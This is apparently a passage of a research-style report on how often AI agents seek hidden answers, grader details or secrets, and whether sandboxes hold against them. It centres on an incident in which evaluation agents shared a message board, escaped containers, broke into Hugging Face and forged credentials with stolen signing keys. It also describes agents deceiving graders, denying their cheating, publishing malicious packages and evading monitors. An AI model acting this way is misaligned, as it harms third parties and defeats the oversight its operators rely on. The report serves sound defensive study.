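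A model's written reasoning can reveal that purpose directly, as it did here when the model stated that it was getting around the scanner. Wijk and colleagues found that the July agents were often explicit about their plans to deceive the grader. Some faked the recorded results of their commands but made no apparent attempt to disguise their reasoning. The researchers suggest this may be because OpenAI tries not to train on the reasoning, which would give models little incentive to make it look innocent.

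That protection can fail. *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* discusses how OpenAI accidentally let graders score models' written reasoning (chain of thought, or CoT) during reinforcement learning. A model trained this way might learn to write reasoning that earns high scores. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* presents current models' poor control over their reasoning as reassuring for oversight, but future models may control it better.

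The monitor may not be trustworthy either. In March 2026, OpenAI was using GPT-5.4 Thinking to review 99.9% of its internal coding traffic. A reader of *How we monitor internal coding agents* asked whether a scheming model would report itself. A researcher agreed that this was a concern and said that OpenAI reviews every session several times with different models, including older ones.

### The cost of false alarms

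Deliberate probing is rare in ordinary work, so even an accurate reviewer can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose 100 of a million sessions involve deliberate probing, and the reviewer flags 90% of those and 0.5% of the rest. It would catch 90 cases and raise about 5,000 false alarms, so fewer than 2% of its alerts would be real. If a second, more careful reviewer checked those alerts and kept 90% of the real cases and 2% of the false ones, 81 real cases and about 100 false alarms would remain. People could investigate that many, but nine more real cases would be missed.

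OpenAI's current system works in stages for much the same reason. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists the stages in order: detectors that read the model's internal activity, a reviewing model, an investigating agent, a further automated investigation and finally people. Only the first stage runs on everything the model writes. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring still adds about 20% to the computing cost of running the models it covers.

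Acting on alerts is also disruptive. If the system reports a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI made the first version of its monitor for long-running models deliberately cautious and has since tuned it to interrupt users less. When OpenAI replayed earlier incidents, the monitor caught considerably more of the misbehaviour than before, and OpenAI judged everything it missed to be minor. In one missed case, after something a model had been using disappeared, the model connected to other machines for no good reason and tried to reach some belonging to its user's colleagues. An operator would want to know about such probing if one of those machines held a signing key.

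An alert also has to reach someone who takes it seriously. On June 27, 2026, a security tool at OpenAI flagged agents scanning the research network. Staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and found that the agents were using a message board, but advised that the run could continue. OpenAI says its expanded monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before agents broke into Hugging Face, though it reached that conclusion after learning what to look for.

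### Low rates over many runs

Critics of relying on behaviour point out that a low rate of probing is no guarantee when a developer runs many agents. OpenAI launched tens of thousands on ExploitGym in July. The table extends the earlier example to 30,000 runs, on the assumption that runs and attempts are independent.

| Share of runs with an attempt | Chance of a leak if every attempt succeeds | Chance of a leak if 1% of attempts succeed |
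|---|---|---|
| 1% | Almost 100% | 95% |
| 0.01% | 95% | 3% |

Improving behaviour a hundredfold still leaves a 95% chance of at least one leak if nothing else is done, and so does using the boundary alone. Doing both reduces the chance to 3%.

Real agents are less independent than this. Copies of one model tend to make the same choices in the same situation, and the July agents passed their discoveries on to one another, so one agent's success could help hundreds of others. A prompt that works on ordinary tasks may also fail on impossible ones, which provoke the most searching. These problems make a measured rate less trustworthy, but they affect boundaries too, because a flaw that one agent finds is usually there for all of them.

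Few people who work on behaviour propose doing without boundaries. OpenAI's technical report says that no single control should count as fully robust, and OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, combines alignment training with sandboxes, blocking safeguards and monitoring. The measures also support each other. If agents probe all the time, staff get used to the alerts and may overlook a serious one, so better behaviour makes monitoring more useful. Developers can also use records of blocked attempts to find which training tasks are teaching agents to search.

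## Do agents look for hidden information without being asked?

The calculations above used invented rates of 1% and 0.01% for how often an agent tries to reach a secret. Published rates vary far more widely, from agents that never went after information they weren't meant to have to agents that did so in nearly every run without being asked. The studies tested different models and also counted different things.

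### Open, forbidden and barred information

Suppose that in the string-slicing task the expected value "ace" is in a readable test file in the agent's workspace. The value is open if nothing rules out reading the file, and forbidden if the agent's instructions or the evident purpose of the task do. If the operator has instead put the value behind a technical barrier, such as another user account or another machine, it is barred.

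Reading an open test file may simply be good work, because programmers read tests to find out what their code should do. If the file is forbidden, reading it shows that the agent will break a rule. Trying to get blocked information takes more effort, and this behaviour matters most for well-protected secrets.

Researchers also define cheating differently. NIST's *Background* to its reviews of agent transcripts counts any solution that defeats the evaluator's intent, even if the agent broke no rule, because the score is misleading either way. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, a July 2026 post from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), counts only actions outside the task's scope or against its rules. An agent that copied "ace" from an open file would be cheating by NIST's definition but perhaps not by AISI's.

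### Files and answers left in the open

Agents readily use open information when it helps. In *SEAR* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), agents wrote programs to control simulated robots, and a separate judge ran each finished program from starting positions the agent had never seen. The agents could still read the simulator's files, which describe the exact shape of each object. Claude Opus 5 read them in 64% of 179 runs on one set of household tasks, 54% of 1,015 runs on a varied version of those tasks, and 88% of 1,743 runs on the hardest set. Kimi K3 read such files in 23% of 1,260 runs on the easier sets. The rules allowed this, so the figures measure how thoroughly agents explore their surroundings, not how often they misbehave.

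The programs could also call the simulator's success check, which the researchers had left available so that a program could stop once it succeeded. On the hardest set, 47% of GPT-5.6 Sol's programs relied on it, compared with 5% of Opus 5's. Yet Opus 5 read description files in most of its runs on that set, so an agent's use of one available source of information does not reliably predict its use of another.

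Thaman tested 13 older models, mostly from 2024 and 2025, in workspaces that held some of the grader's files alongside the task files. The instructions didn't forbid using them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 never used an exploit on the standard tasks, while DeepSeek-R1-Zero used one in 13.9% of runs. Only 24% of the exploits relied on leaked information. The rest included faking intermediate results and tampering with the scoring code. The average exploit rate was 6.5%, so agents would have used leaked information in perhaps one or two runs in a hundred.

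The coding company Cursor reports a much higher figure. Many coding benchmarks use real bugs that have since been fixed, so the fix is often on the public web or in the repository's history. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* describes an automated audit of 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 on one such benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. The agent found the fix on the web in 57% of attempts and in the repository's history in 9%. In 63% of its successful attempts, it had retrieved the fix instead of working it out.

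Cursor then removed the history and blocked every network connection except those needed to install software packages. The scores fell by very different amounts.

| Model | Benchmark | Score with known answers in reach | Score with them out of reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | SWE-bench Pro | 87.1% | 73.0% |
| Composer 2.5 (Cursor's own) | SWE-bench Pro | 74.7% | 54.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | SWE-bench Multilingual | 91.2% | 82.0% |
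| Composer 2.5 | SWE-bench Multilingual | 79.2% | 71.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | SWE-bench Multilingual | 77.8% | 74.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | SWE-bench Multilingual | 76.3% | 76.1% |

The audit and the scores suggest that Opus 4.8 often looked up fixes it could have written. If it retrieved the fix in 63% of its successes, those tasks made up about 55 of its 87 points on SWE-bench Pro. Its score fell by only 14 points when it lost access, so it apparently solved about three-quarters of those tasks on its own the second time. This is a rough estimate, because the automated auditor may have misjudged some attempts and scores vary between runs.

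CAISI's transcript reviews found far less copying. *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, by Hamin and Edelman, reports that the walkthrough look-ups by GPT-5 and o3 mentioned earlier account for only 0.3% of runs on the Cybench security tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, agents used newer versions of the code to solve the task in 0.1% of runs, all of them by o3 on two of the 498 tasks. CAISI also saw Claude Opus 4 look through later changes in a repository's history, but did not see it look at the fix for the bug it was working on. These figures are lower bounds, and the models are old. Cursor's results suggest that newer models look up more, since Opus 4.6 lost almost nothing when it could no longer reach the answers, while Opus 4.8 lost nine points on the same benchmark.

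Some answers can't be hidden from an agent because they are in a file it needs for the task. CORE-Bench asks agents to reproduce published research, and one task told the agent to run three programs and report the labels on the resulting plot. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (Mohl, Gardner-Challis et al., 2026) reports that the agent read the labels in the plotting program and never ran any of the three. The benchmark's designers had to leave the plotting program readable because an agent following the instructions would also have needed it.

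### What agents do when the setting tells them to keep out

*CHEATBENCH* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents open forbidden information. Each task makes clear that the agent should do its own work, for instance by presenting the task as a job interview. Most tasks also contain a clue, such as a leftover log, that leads to a reference answer or another candidate's submission. Opening this material counts as cheating, though finding the clue does not. Few of the prompts mention the material, so the agent usually has to infer that it is off limits.

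In one task, the agent enters a drawing competition where the pictures are judged against a hidden rubric. A configuration file contains the rubric's location, and an agent that opens the rubric has cheated. In another task, the agent designs a protein so that its manager can assess its skill, and a log points to a colleague's successful designs.

The benchmark has ten categories, and an agent's overall score is the average across them. The nine agents scored from 11.2% to 77.9%.

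| Agent | Overall | Read the hidden rubric | Read a colleague's designs | Looked for an existing bug fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 11% | 0% | 20% | 0% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 39% | 0% | 10% | 50% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 46% | 90% | 35% | 10% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 47% | 0% | 70% | 0% |
| Kimi K3 | 70% | 56% | 95% | 53% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 72% | 40% | 90% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 75% | 100% | 95% | 68% |
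| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 75% | 100% | 100% | 5% |
| Grok 4.7 | 78% | 100% | 100% | 15% |

Agents with similar overall scores behaved very differently on particular tasks. The overall scores of Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra are one point apart, but Claude Fable 5.1 read the hidden rubric in 90% of runs and GPT-6 Astra never did.

The overall score covers more than looking for hidden information. An agent also loses marks for getting help from a chess engine, running code when the interviewer has banned it, or shifting a forecast towards the user's opinion. Six categories are mainly about opening or seeking hidden material. The average across those six is about 14% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 86% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, which replaces Grok 4.7 as the worst.

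Some agents recognised that the material was off limits and opened it anyway. In the protein task, the checker rejected seven of Claude Opus 5's designs. The agent then found the colleague's file, wrote that using it would misrepresent its own abilities, and opened it with its next command.

Agents also didn't cheat less when they voiced a suspicion that their honesty was being tested. They cheated in 74.6% of those runs and in 62.3% of the others. Suspicion may still have an effect that this comparison doesn't capture. An agent that finds an obvious clue is more likely both to suspect a trap and to have something to open, and some agents may have had suspicions they didn't write down.

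Newer models cheat less often in Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that the security company launched in December 2026. It records how often agents cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, GPT-6.2 Sol in 1.1%, Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. A Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), gives 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

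Gray Swan's definition of cheating is also broad. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) lists tampering with the scorer, crossing a boundary, and reaching a goal in a way that undermines it. One agent freed space in a shared store by deleting a large file that another team was still using, which is bad behaviour but doesn't involve looking for a secret.

Both studies tested Claude Opus 5.5, Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, and in both, Opus 5.5 cheated far less than the other two. This suggests that much of the difference comes from the models rather than from how either organisation wrote its tests.

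### Attempts to get past a barrier

AISI's study comes closest to measuring attempts on protected secrets. AISI asked five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.7, to find capture flags by hacking a simulated target within a stated scope and set of rules. All five tried to cheat in some runs. Cheating didn't consistently rise or fall with capability, and AISI infers that the details of a model's training matter a good deal.

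Some agents attacked systems outside the exercise, including the machine they were running on, or probed the evaluation software to see whether it would leak the solution. Others only searched the internet for published answers, which doesn't require bypassing any restrictions. The rate of attempts to get barred information was therefore probably lower than the overall rate. However, AISI treats the totals as lower bounds because the model that counted the attempts may have missed some.

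In one case, a mistake in the set-up made the task impossible. The agent kept looking for another way to get the flag, and eventually ran code on an outside internet service to try to reach AISI's evaluation infrastructure. The attempt set off a security alert. Nothing leaked, but AISI says the attempt could have succeeded against less secure infrastructure.

In a pilot, the robotics researchers also tried to hide the simulator's success check. They blocked only the usual way of calling it, and Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each found another way within a single session. The researchers don't report how many sessions they ran, so the pilot shows that the agents could find the check but not how often they would try.

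Wang, Li and colleagues wanted to withhold task instructions from agents that kept notes from one task to the next. Opus 5's notes already quoted one of the hidden instructions word for word, and a later version matched 27 of 160 instructions in one set of tasks. The agent had seen the wording in earlier work and, in this case, had not gone looking for it. An operator who blocks access to a secret may therefore also need to check what the agent has kept from previous sessions.

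Asking the agent afterwards doesn't reliably reveal an attempt. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that most of the models AISI tested would not admit to cheating. AISI found that the models called their own cheating wrong less than half the time. Sometimes they described the action but insisted the rules allowed it, which may have been an honest misunderstanding. Their written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating either. In some runs, a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then went ahead.

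### Why the rates differ so much

The studies differ in what they told agents, in whether an honest agent could succeed, and in whether they count attempts that fail.

| Study | Rule against the shortcut | Could honest work succeed? | Do failed attempts count? | Rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hamin and Edelman | Missing or unclear in places | Yes, by design | No | 0.1–4.8% by type of cheating |
| Thaman | None stated | Yes | Some do | 0–13.9% by model |
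| AISI | Stated scope and rules | Yes, apart from set-up errors | Yes | Above zero for every model |
| Phan and colleagues | Mostly implied | Often not | In some categories | 11.2–77.9% by model |

CheatBench's high rates come largely from tasks that can't be completed honestly, so they describe how agents behave when honest work keeps failing. The mathematics problems were open research questions. In one visual task, the agent counts jigsaw pieces and the checker rejects the correct number. In the drawing competition, every valid picture stays in sixth place, however good it is. Phan and colleagues tried to make success look possible so that agents wouldn't treat the tasks as broken.

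Thaman found the same effect on harder tasks that could still be solved honestly. These tasks offered the same shortcuts as the easier ones, but honest solutions took a median of 23 tool calls instead of 12. The exploit rate rose for all 13 models, from 11.8% to 19.6% for o3 and from zero to 1.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. When Thaman linked tasks into longer chains, the rate jumped at the fifth step, the first whose result the agent could not check on its own.

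However, difficulty can't explain Cursor's results if Opus 4.8 could have solved most of the bugs it looked up. Copying a fix takes only a few commands, so the agent may have done it because it was quicker, whether or not it was stuck. In Thaman's study, agents explicitly justified 72% of the exploits in their reasoning, and they often described the shortcut as efficient.

**Clarity of the rules.** Some agents respond much more strongly to an explicit rule than others, as with the ban in the machine-learning tasks above. Adding "Don't cheat!" to the CheatBench prompts cut GPT-6 Astra's score from 47.4% to 2.8%, but Gemini 3.8 Flash's only from 74.9% to 58.9%.

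Small changes in wording can also matter when they change what the agent seems to be asked to do. Phan and colleagues repeated a chess test whose prompt asked agents to beat the best chess programs, which no language model can do on its own. GPT-6 Astra consulted a chess engine in 90% of 20 games. When the prompt instead asked it to show its ability against other players, the rate fell to 15%.

CAISI found that its own instructions had contributed to the problem. It had never told agents not to look up Cybench flags online. On CVE-Bench, another benchmark, it had forbidden them to look up any further details of a software flaw, although a human researcher would normally download the program's source code. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* advises evaluators to state all the rules they intend to enforce and no others. CAISI's new CVE-Bench prompt allows agents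 to study the source code but not to look up exploits or detailed analyses of the flaw.

CAISI now runs its coding tests offline and limits agents to approved sites in its security tests. It also recommends removing leftover files and version histories that contain solutions. It doesn't recommend cutting off the internet for every test, because some tasks need internet access and an agent without it may look less capable than it would be in real use.

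The harness also affects how often an agent cheats. Averaged over nine CheatBench categories, Muse Spark 1.3 cheated in 41.6% of runs with its developer's harness and 96.6% with a general-purpose one. Phan and colleagues don't establish which feature of the harness caused the difference. Cheating rates changed much less for most of the other five agents they compared this way.

Agents can also learn from one another. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents that shared a record of their work. When agents were told that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, when the record was empty, and 94% of those that saw a teammate's accepted cheat did the same. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. The experiments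 studied cheating on tests rather than searching for secrets, but they suggest that rates from agents working alone may underestimate the rates among agents that share their discoveries, as those on OpenAI's message board did in July.

CAISI found that unsuccessful attempts to cheat were much more common than successful ones. For example, agents edited tests that the grader later restored, or weakened a local copy of the server they were supposed to attack. Hamin and Edelman's percentages exclude unsuccessful attempts, while AISI's include them.

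Models do much of the judging, and their mistakes can distort the measured rate when the behavior is rare. Mohl and colleagues compared two models' judgments with people's on whether an agent had gained access to information that gave away the answer. GPT-5.4 flagged 70% of the clear cases and 16% of the other transcripts, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged 42% and 5%. If 5% of transcripts contained a clear case, GPT-5.4 would flag about 19% of all transcripts and Sonnet 4.6 about 7%, and most of each model's flags would be wrong. The models also flagged nearly every run on CVE-Bench, where the task includes looking for information that a system is meant to protect.

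CAISI's remedy is to start with reviewer models that flag too much, have people check the results, and refine the criteria. These models became more reliable when given the intended solution, and CAISI combines the verdicts of several. Thaman avoided model judges by applying fixed rules to the logs. A manual check of 50 flagged runs found three false alarms, but such rules can miss tricks they weren't written to catch. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants shortcuts in command-line tasks so that a program can detect their use. This makes the counts dependable, but only for the planted shortcuts.

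### Few figures for monitor prompts and signing keys

Almost all these measurements concern answers, grading code or other material that would raise a score. None measures how often agents look for a signing key or a monitor prompt. CheatBench's hidden rubric is the closest to a monitor prompt, because it describes how the agent's work will be judged. Three of the nine agents never read it, and three read it in every run.

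Those rates may not carry over to oversight secrets, because an answer helps with the task immediately. A monitor prompt is useful mainly to an agent whose actions the monitor keeps blocking, and a signing key only to one that needs a signature. An agent that rarely meets these obstacles may not look for either secret often. The results on hard tasks suggest that it will search more when it does meet one, as Anthropic's agent did when it looked for other credentials after a login failed.

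Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public complaints about agents in everyday use. A model sorted the complaints into overlapping categories, labelling 237 (6.6%) as unauthorised access and 49 (1.4%) as misuse of credentials. Nobody has verified the complaints, and the collection doesn't count sessions in which nothing went wrong, so these percentages don't give a rate per run.

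## Do the boundaries hold against an agent that tries to cross them?

Few published studies test this directly. Houlamy and colleagues told their attacking agent not to leave its container, and Atinafu and Cohen left escapes out of their study. The most detailed evidence comes from an accident in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing got past several of the boundaries around them, broke into Hugging Face and obtained signing keys from both companies' systems.

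### The boundary OpenAI intended

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, the hacking test described earlier, with some safeguards turned off to measure what the models could do. The agents worked in containers inside virtual machines. They had no direct internet access and were not supposed to have contact with one another.

The agents still needed to install software, so OpenAI ran its own copy of Artifactory, a commercial service that stores software packages and fetches missing ones from public sites. The agents could request packages from Artifactory but couldn't contact the public sites themselves. This reduces direct outside connections, but it gives Artifactory the internet access that the agents lack.

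Many runs shared the same Artifactory service and login, so Artifactory was part of the boundary between agents as well as the boundary between the agents and the internet, and it failed in both roles.

| Boundary | Purpose | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Separation between runs | Keeping agents from communicating | From May, agents left one another notes in Artifactory |
| Limits on outgoing connections | Keeping agents off the internet | The limits blocked a direct attempt, but agents got Artifactory to make requests for them |
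| Agents' limited rights in Artifactory | Letting them fetch packages and little else | Flaws gave agents administrator rights in June and again in July |
| The agents' containers | Protecting the virtual machines that ran them | Two agents gained administrator rights over theirs on July 9 |
| Artifactory's own container | Protecting the server that ran it | Agents broke out on July 19 through a published flaw that OpenAI hadn't fixed |

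The agents left the first notes without exploiting any flaw, because they had permission to write to parts of Artifactory. A security review limited to finding bugs would have missed this.

Some boundaries held. The network limits stopped the direct attempt, and Hugging Face's systems refused one agent's requests for wider access. Agents took over a program that a customer of the cloud company Modal had left open to the internet. They gained full control of that customer's container but got no further, and Modal says its own isolation was never compromised.

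### What the agents reached

On July 10, an agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset and shared them. Over the next three days, agents combined these with flaws in Hugging Face's own systems to run code on 41 production servers and download four private code repositories. They collected credentials for the company's cloud accounts, databases, private network and internal messaging. The cryptographer Matthew Green (2026) adds in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* that they searched Hugging Face's Slack messages for information about their own test and its grader.

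Agents then turned back to OpenAI's research systems. On July 19, they read 956 secrets from a cloud service where OpenAI stored credentials, including some for the sensors of its security monitoring tool. Those sensor credentials are oversight secrets in the strict sense, because the tool watches the network the agents were attacking. OpenAI doesn't report that agents used them to interfere with the tool, which had already raised an alert that day. But an operator who stores monitoring credentials with its other secrets can lose them all in one break-in.

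### When staff noticed

OpenAI's staff first noticed a problem in late May, when an internal team saw an agent using the message board and reaching the internet without permission. Responders let the run continue after the scanning alert of June 27. On July 4, the agents' traffic overwhelmed Artifactory and it stopped working. Responders investigated the next day and found that an intruder had gained administrator access.

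They took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the flaw they had found and rebuilt Artifactory. Tests resumed on July 7. Early on July 8, agents reached the internet again by a different route. The repair had closed one route, but agents could still reach a complicated service with internet access.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the leaders handling the July 5 response didn't know about the message board or understand why it mattered. The team that had seen it in May evidently hadn't passed the warning on to them.

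Hugging Face announced a break-in on July 16. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer concerned about its own data. On July 19, the monitoring tool flagged unusual activity by Artifactory's accounts, 54 days after agents had first used the service to reach the internet. The two companies linked the break-in to this activity on July 20, when OpenAI found stolen credentials that Hugging Face had already replaced.

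Even the July 19 alert, which came at 12:03 UTC, didn't stop the agents quickly. Agents read the 956 secrets at 14:43 and had broken out of Artifactory's container by 16:00. Responders began stopping the runs at 17:37, five and a half hours after the alert.

### The stolen signing keys

Artifactory signs the credentials it issues so that it can recognise them later. Agents first abused this signing process in June, without obtaining the signing key. A flaw made the service issue a validly signed administrator credential to an agent entitled only to an ordinary one.

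On July 13, agents ran their own code inside Artifactory. The service could read its signing key, so any code running as part of it could too. The agents copied the key to an outside site and used it to forge an administrator credential that Artifactory accepted.

If a hardware key store had held the key, the agents could have forged credentials only while they controlled Artifactory.

Six days later, agents running a different internal model found the key again in a separate test. Earlier agents had left the encrypted key in a part of Artifactory's storage that anyone could read without logging in. They had also left the material needed to decrypt it and some code for forging credentials. The new agents used these to regain administrator access.

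The forged credential worked because the key hadn't changed since the theft, which OpenAI discovered only in the investigation that began on July 19. Replacing keys on a fixed schedule helps because it doesn't depend on anyone noticing a theft. If OpenAI had replaced the key every day, the stolen copy would have been useless by July 19. Deleting the accounts that agents had created wouldn't have been enough, because anyone with the key could make new credentials.

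Hugging Face had a similar loss. On July 12, agents used signing material from its production systems to forge a credential, then used it to download a 731-megabyte private file belonging to CyberGym, a benchmark related to ExploitGym.

All these keys signed access credentials rather than logs, but a logging service that stored its key the same way would be just as exposed.

### Capture flags computed from a default value

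The models that CAISI caught guessing capture flags all failed, but the July agents could compute theirs because ExploitGym generates its flags from a seed and its code is public. Wijk and colleagues, who investigated the incident for METR and Redwood Research, report that agents worked out how to do this within hours of setting up their message board. One agent later retrieved a real flag from its target and confirmed that it matched the value computed from the default seed.

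The weakness was the unchanged default. A secret seed for each run, as in SplitBench, would have protected the flags even though the code is public. A grader could also refuse to start with the default value, so nobody has to remember to change it.

OpenAI's grader checked only whether the flag was correct, so a computed flag would have passed. An agent could have received full credit for an unsolvable task, and the benchmark would have overstated the model's hacking ability.

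### What the agents wanted

About 1,200 agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files on the main message board between July 8 and July 13. Around 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% joined in. A few agents declined to help, and OpenAI quotes some that recognised the attack as unethical.

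According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents mainly wanted to learn how the grader worked, not to steal the answers. They hoped that records of other ExploitGym runs on Hugging Face would show this. Many of the agents were already confident that their tasks were impossible, so there was no legitimate solution to steal. The agents had a way to compute the flags, but the published description of ExploitGym had led them to expect a check on how they obtained the flags.

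OpenAI emphasizes the search for solutions more, calling it a primary driver of the incident. The two accounts are compatible if agents first looked for answers and later concentrated on the grader. OpenAI also notes that many agents kept attacking Hugging Face days after finding the right flag.

The agents were therefore mistaken about the secret they were trying to learn. Their uncertainty about the grader didn't discourage them and probably prolonged the attack. If they had known that a correct flag was enough, they might have submitted one and stopped, which would have spoiled the test but might have spared Hugging Face.

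Some agents deliberately risked failing their own tasks to run experiments for the group. An operator therefore can't assume an agent will avoid an action just because it might ruin the agent's score.

Sharing also made each discovery more useful to the agents. If each of 1,200 agents independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a way out, there is about a 70% chance that at least one succeeds. If the agents are isolated, only one or two are likely to get out, but if they can share the method, all 1,200 may use it. Keeping agents apart limits the harm from flaws that nobody has found yet.

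The evidence on motives is better than the evidence on boundaries. Wijk and colleagues worked at OpenAI for six days and analysed about 1,300 transcripts, mostly using AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. Their remit did not include the extent of the security compromise, so the public depends mainly on OpenAI for that evidence. OpenAI had the security company CrowdStrike validate its key findings.

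### Incidents that required no escape

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own evaluation runs and found three incidents involving six runs, the earliest in April (quoted in Willison, 2026). Claude's instructions had described the exercise as a simulation without internet access, but Claude did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its evaluation partner.

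Claude treated the real systems it found as part of the exercise and broke into them by basic means, such as guessing weak passwords. It targeted one company whose name happened to match the fictional target's. In the most serious case, it published a malicious package on PyPI, the public index of Python software. The package ran on 15 real systems in the hour or so before automated scanners had it removed.

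Six runs in 141,006 is roughly one in 23,500, but this doesn't measure how often Claude escapes from a sandbox, because Claude didn't have to escape and the total includes any runs that really were offline. The incidents show that an operator should test a boundary before relying on it. A simple attempt to reach an outside address from inside the sandbox would have revealed the open connection.

*AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue* (Bhushan, 2026) describes a security challenge that AISI ran 122 times with several models, deliberately giving the agents internet access. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet, including trying to add malicious code to a public software project and trying to manipulate a maintainer into approving it. The sandbox worked as intended, but it allowed actions that the agents weren't authorised to take.

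| Organisation | Internet access | What went wrong | Runs or agents involved |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Blocked, except through shared services | Agents exploited a shared service | About 1,200 on the message board, about 700 in the attack |
| Anthropic | Open by mistake | The set-up didn't match the instructions | 6 of 141,006 runs |
| AISI | Open on purpose | Agents went beyond their authority | 10 of 122 runs |

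AISI's rate of 8% isn't comparable to Anthropic's far lower rate, because AISI's figure covers a single challenge in which every agent could reach the internet, while Anthropic reviewed many different evaluations.

A stronger sandbox would have prevented much of the trouble at OpenAI. At Anthropic, the intended sandbox would have been enough if somebody had set it up correctly. Neither change would have helped AISI, because its task allowed internet access. The Coalition for Secure AI treats this as a separate problem, because a sandbox determines what an agent can reach but not what it may do there. It recommends tying each permission to a particular person, action, resource and set of conditions, and never letting an agent pass on more authority than it received.

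### How OpenAI changed its containment

On July 20, OpenAI blocked ExploitGym from running and required microVMs for all work in the affected research environment. At first, it also blocked all outgoing connections from that work. It cut off access to Artifactory and later removed the service from the environment. Its August technical report sets out a longer programme of measures, most of which correspond to something that failed in July.

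| Change | Failure in July |
|---|---|
| MicroVMs for high-risk or untrusted code | Agents broke out of containers |
| Two independent layers of network limits | Agents got round one set of limits through a shared service |
| Removal of Artifactory | It carried messages between agents and requests to the internet |
| Decoy tripwires and other new alarms | Agents explored internal systems for weeks |
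| Regular attacks on the containment by OpenAI's own models | Agents found flaws before staff did |
| Central tools for halting evaluations | Runs continued for hours after an alert |

The attack's main route ran through Artifactory, which was outside the sandbox, so microVMs alone would not have stopped the attack. Removing Artifactory did more to close that route.

One network layer operates at the sandbox and the other across the wider cluster. OpenAI has also tried to prevent a compromised service from changing its own network limits. How much protection the second layer adds depends on how independent it is of the first. If an agent has a 10% chance of getting past each layer and the two fail independently, it has a 1% chance of getting past both, but if the same mistake affects both layers, that chance may be close to 10%.

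The August plan kept one shared service, a cache that gives some research work controlled access to web pages. In May, agents had misused this cache, together with credentials they found in public, to create a repository on Hugging Face. Limiting the cache to approved work reduces the risk, but anyone who relies on it has to trust that it only returns pages.

The changes didn't prevent another failure in September, when, as Green recounts, OpenAI caught an agent contacting an outside chatbot through DNS, the system that translates internet names into addresses. Khan had already found a similar gap in Docker's sandbox, whose network filter didn't cover name lookups. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, whereas in May the work had continued after staff saw an agent reach the internet.

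OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes stricter controls. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and the company's strongest models continually test the containment. A central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. If someone had given that order soon after the alert on July 19, the agents would have had no time to read the 956 secrets. But someone still has to decide to give the order, and the responders on June 27 chose not to stop the run.

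### Whether sandboxing can be enough

One of Green's concerns is that agents in separate sandboxes influenced one another. He argues that the July agents had the two parts of a computer worm: instructions that hijack an agent, and an agent that passes them on. The instructions could spread through email, Slack or shared documents instead of the package cache. OpenAI has found that models will spread such self-replicating instructions, though Green knows of no case outside tests.

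This is a serious problem for sandboxing because most useful agents have to read and write messages. A sandbox can stop code from crossing a boundary but still let through text that changes what another agent does. An operator can reduce the risk by closing unnecessary channels and monitoring the rest, but safety still depends partly on whether the receiving agent ignores bad instructions.

#### Ordinary failures that can be fixed

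Thomas Ptacek, also quoted by Willison, sees little new in the escapes. He believes someone could build a tool around an openly available model from 2025 that would escape a sandbox like OpenAI's and attack most networks. He thinks the July incident is surprising only to people who assumed OpenAI had better sandboxes. The developer Martin Alderson was one of them. He had expected trouble from badly configured sandboxes on users' machines, and thinks the escapes may reveal something about how the leading AI companies approach security.

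Much of the record supports this view. Agents shared a login, the flags used a default seed, and stolen key material remained where anyone could read it. Green points out that the flaw that agents used to break out of Artifactory's container had been public for weeks. Established security practice could have prevented each of these failures.

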